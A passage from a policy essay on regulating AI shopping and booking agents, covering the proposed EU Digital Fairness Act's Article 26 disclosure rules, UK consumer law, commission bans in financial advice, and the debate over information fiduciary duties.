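Article 26 deals with software that can make contracts for a consumer, including a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has any other conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose.

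A traveller might tell an agent to book any suitable room under €150 without checking first. An agent funded by subscriptions could go ahead, but one that earns a commission from the hotel would have to stop, disclose the commission and wait for the traveller to respond. This gives operators a commercial reason to avoid commissions, because frequent interruptions make an agent less useful.

The article on Legal 500, by lawyers at the firm William Fry, calls this a duty of loyalty. That seems too generous, because the agent may still propose the hotel that pays as long as it discloses the payment. The traveller sees that hotel and the notice, but not the better hotel the agent passed over. If nearly every hotel pays, the notice will appear on nearly every booking, and people will probably learn to click through it as they do with cookie banners.

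Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not cover an investment service like Schwab's. A chatbot that only recommends a hotel and leaves the traveller to book it does not appear to meet the definition. The general rules on misleading people would still apply to it, and Article 10 might too, though courts would probably have to decide whether a chatbot's sentences are part of an "interface".

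The UK is relying on existing law. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) stated that agents fall under the same consumer rules as any other product. Companies must treat people fairly, act in good faith, and not leave out key information. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. A broad duty like this adapts more easily to new kinds of steering than a detailed rule, but companies are less sure what it requires until the CMA brings a case.

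### Banning commission payments

Disclosure leaves the operator's bias in place. A stricter rule would ban the payment that causes it. The UK did this for retail investment advice at the start of 2013, when it stopped advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommended. Clients now pay a fee they agree with the adviser.

The UK's ban on commissions seems to have reduced biased advice. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions, and that product charges had fallen by at least the amount of those commissions. Advice did not clearly become cheaper, and some clients paid more for it.

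But fewer people got advice. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the regulator and the UK Treasury published in 2016, reported that the share of retail investment products sold without advice had risen from around 40 percent in 2011–12 to around two-thirds in 2014–15. The share of advice firms that asked clients to have portfolios of more than £100,000 rose from 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015.

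It is hard to tell how much of this the ban caused. At the same time, the regulator was raising the qualifications advisers needed, several banks were withdrawing from advice after mis-selling scandals, and investing online was becoming easier. Some people who went without advice may have been better off than they would have been with biased advice. Still, a visible fee puts people off in a way that a hidden one doesn't, and those with little to invest have the most reason to refuse to pay it.

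A hotel site would probably face the same problem. Suppose it earns 15 percent on a €100 room. Under a ban, it would have to charge the traveller that €15 instead. Even if the hotel cut its price to €85, many travellers would find the hotel on the site and then book directly to avoid the fee.

A milder rule would let hotels pay the site, but require the same fixed sum per booking from each. Equal payments can't change the order in which the site lists hotels, as the earlier price-comparison formula shows. A percentage commission would still favour expensive hotels, because 15 percent of a €200 room is twice 15 percent of a €100 room. Even with a fixed sum, the site would have no reason to list a hotel that refused to pay.

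### A duty of loyalty to users

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe their users some of the duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest. Balkin argues that the law imposes such duties because clients depend on experts, hand over sensitive information and can't easily check the experts' work. Users are in much the same position with large online companies.

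The proposed duties are narrower than a doctor's. Companies could still make money from users' data and show ads, but they could not invite people's trust and then use it against them. For example, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain wrote in a magazine article that year that a map service should not send someone to the airport past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid it $20.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen reject the idea that online platforms should owe their users fiduciary duties like those doctors owe patients. They point out that a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' when the business depends on advertising. They also doubt the comparison with doctors, who don't earn most of their income by selling access to their patients. In their view, a vague duty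 of loyalty would make these companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger remedies, such as breaking them up or restricting how they make money.

The objection about shareholders is the weaker one. As Balkin replied in a later article, directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as safety rules already do.

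The conflict with the business model is more serious. A strict duty of loyalty would forbid the Lisbon site from ranking Hotel B above the slightly more suitable Hotel A because of a payment. On a site where hotels pay different rates, this would effectively ban considering payment at all. A looser duty might allow the ranking, since Hotel B is nearly as good. Judges would have to decide how large a gap in suitability breaches the duty, and they would need the operator's scores to measure it.

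There is some evidence that even the prospect of a fiduciary duty can change what people are sold. In 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed one for brokers who advise on retirement savings. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) found that sales of high-cost variable annuities, a type of retirement investment, then fell by about half, and they estimated that investors were better off overall. A court struck the rule down in 2018. But disloyalty is easier to prove for a broker than it would be for a ranking, because brokers recommend products to one client at a time and keep records of why.

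The history of airline reservation systems gives some support to Khan and Pozen's preference for structural remedies. Two decades of rules had only restrained the airlines' motive to favor their own flights in the systems they owned, and selling their stakes removed it. But separation ends only self-preferencing, and an independent system can still sell the top positions on the screen.
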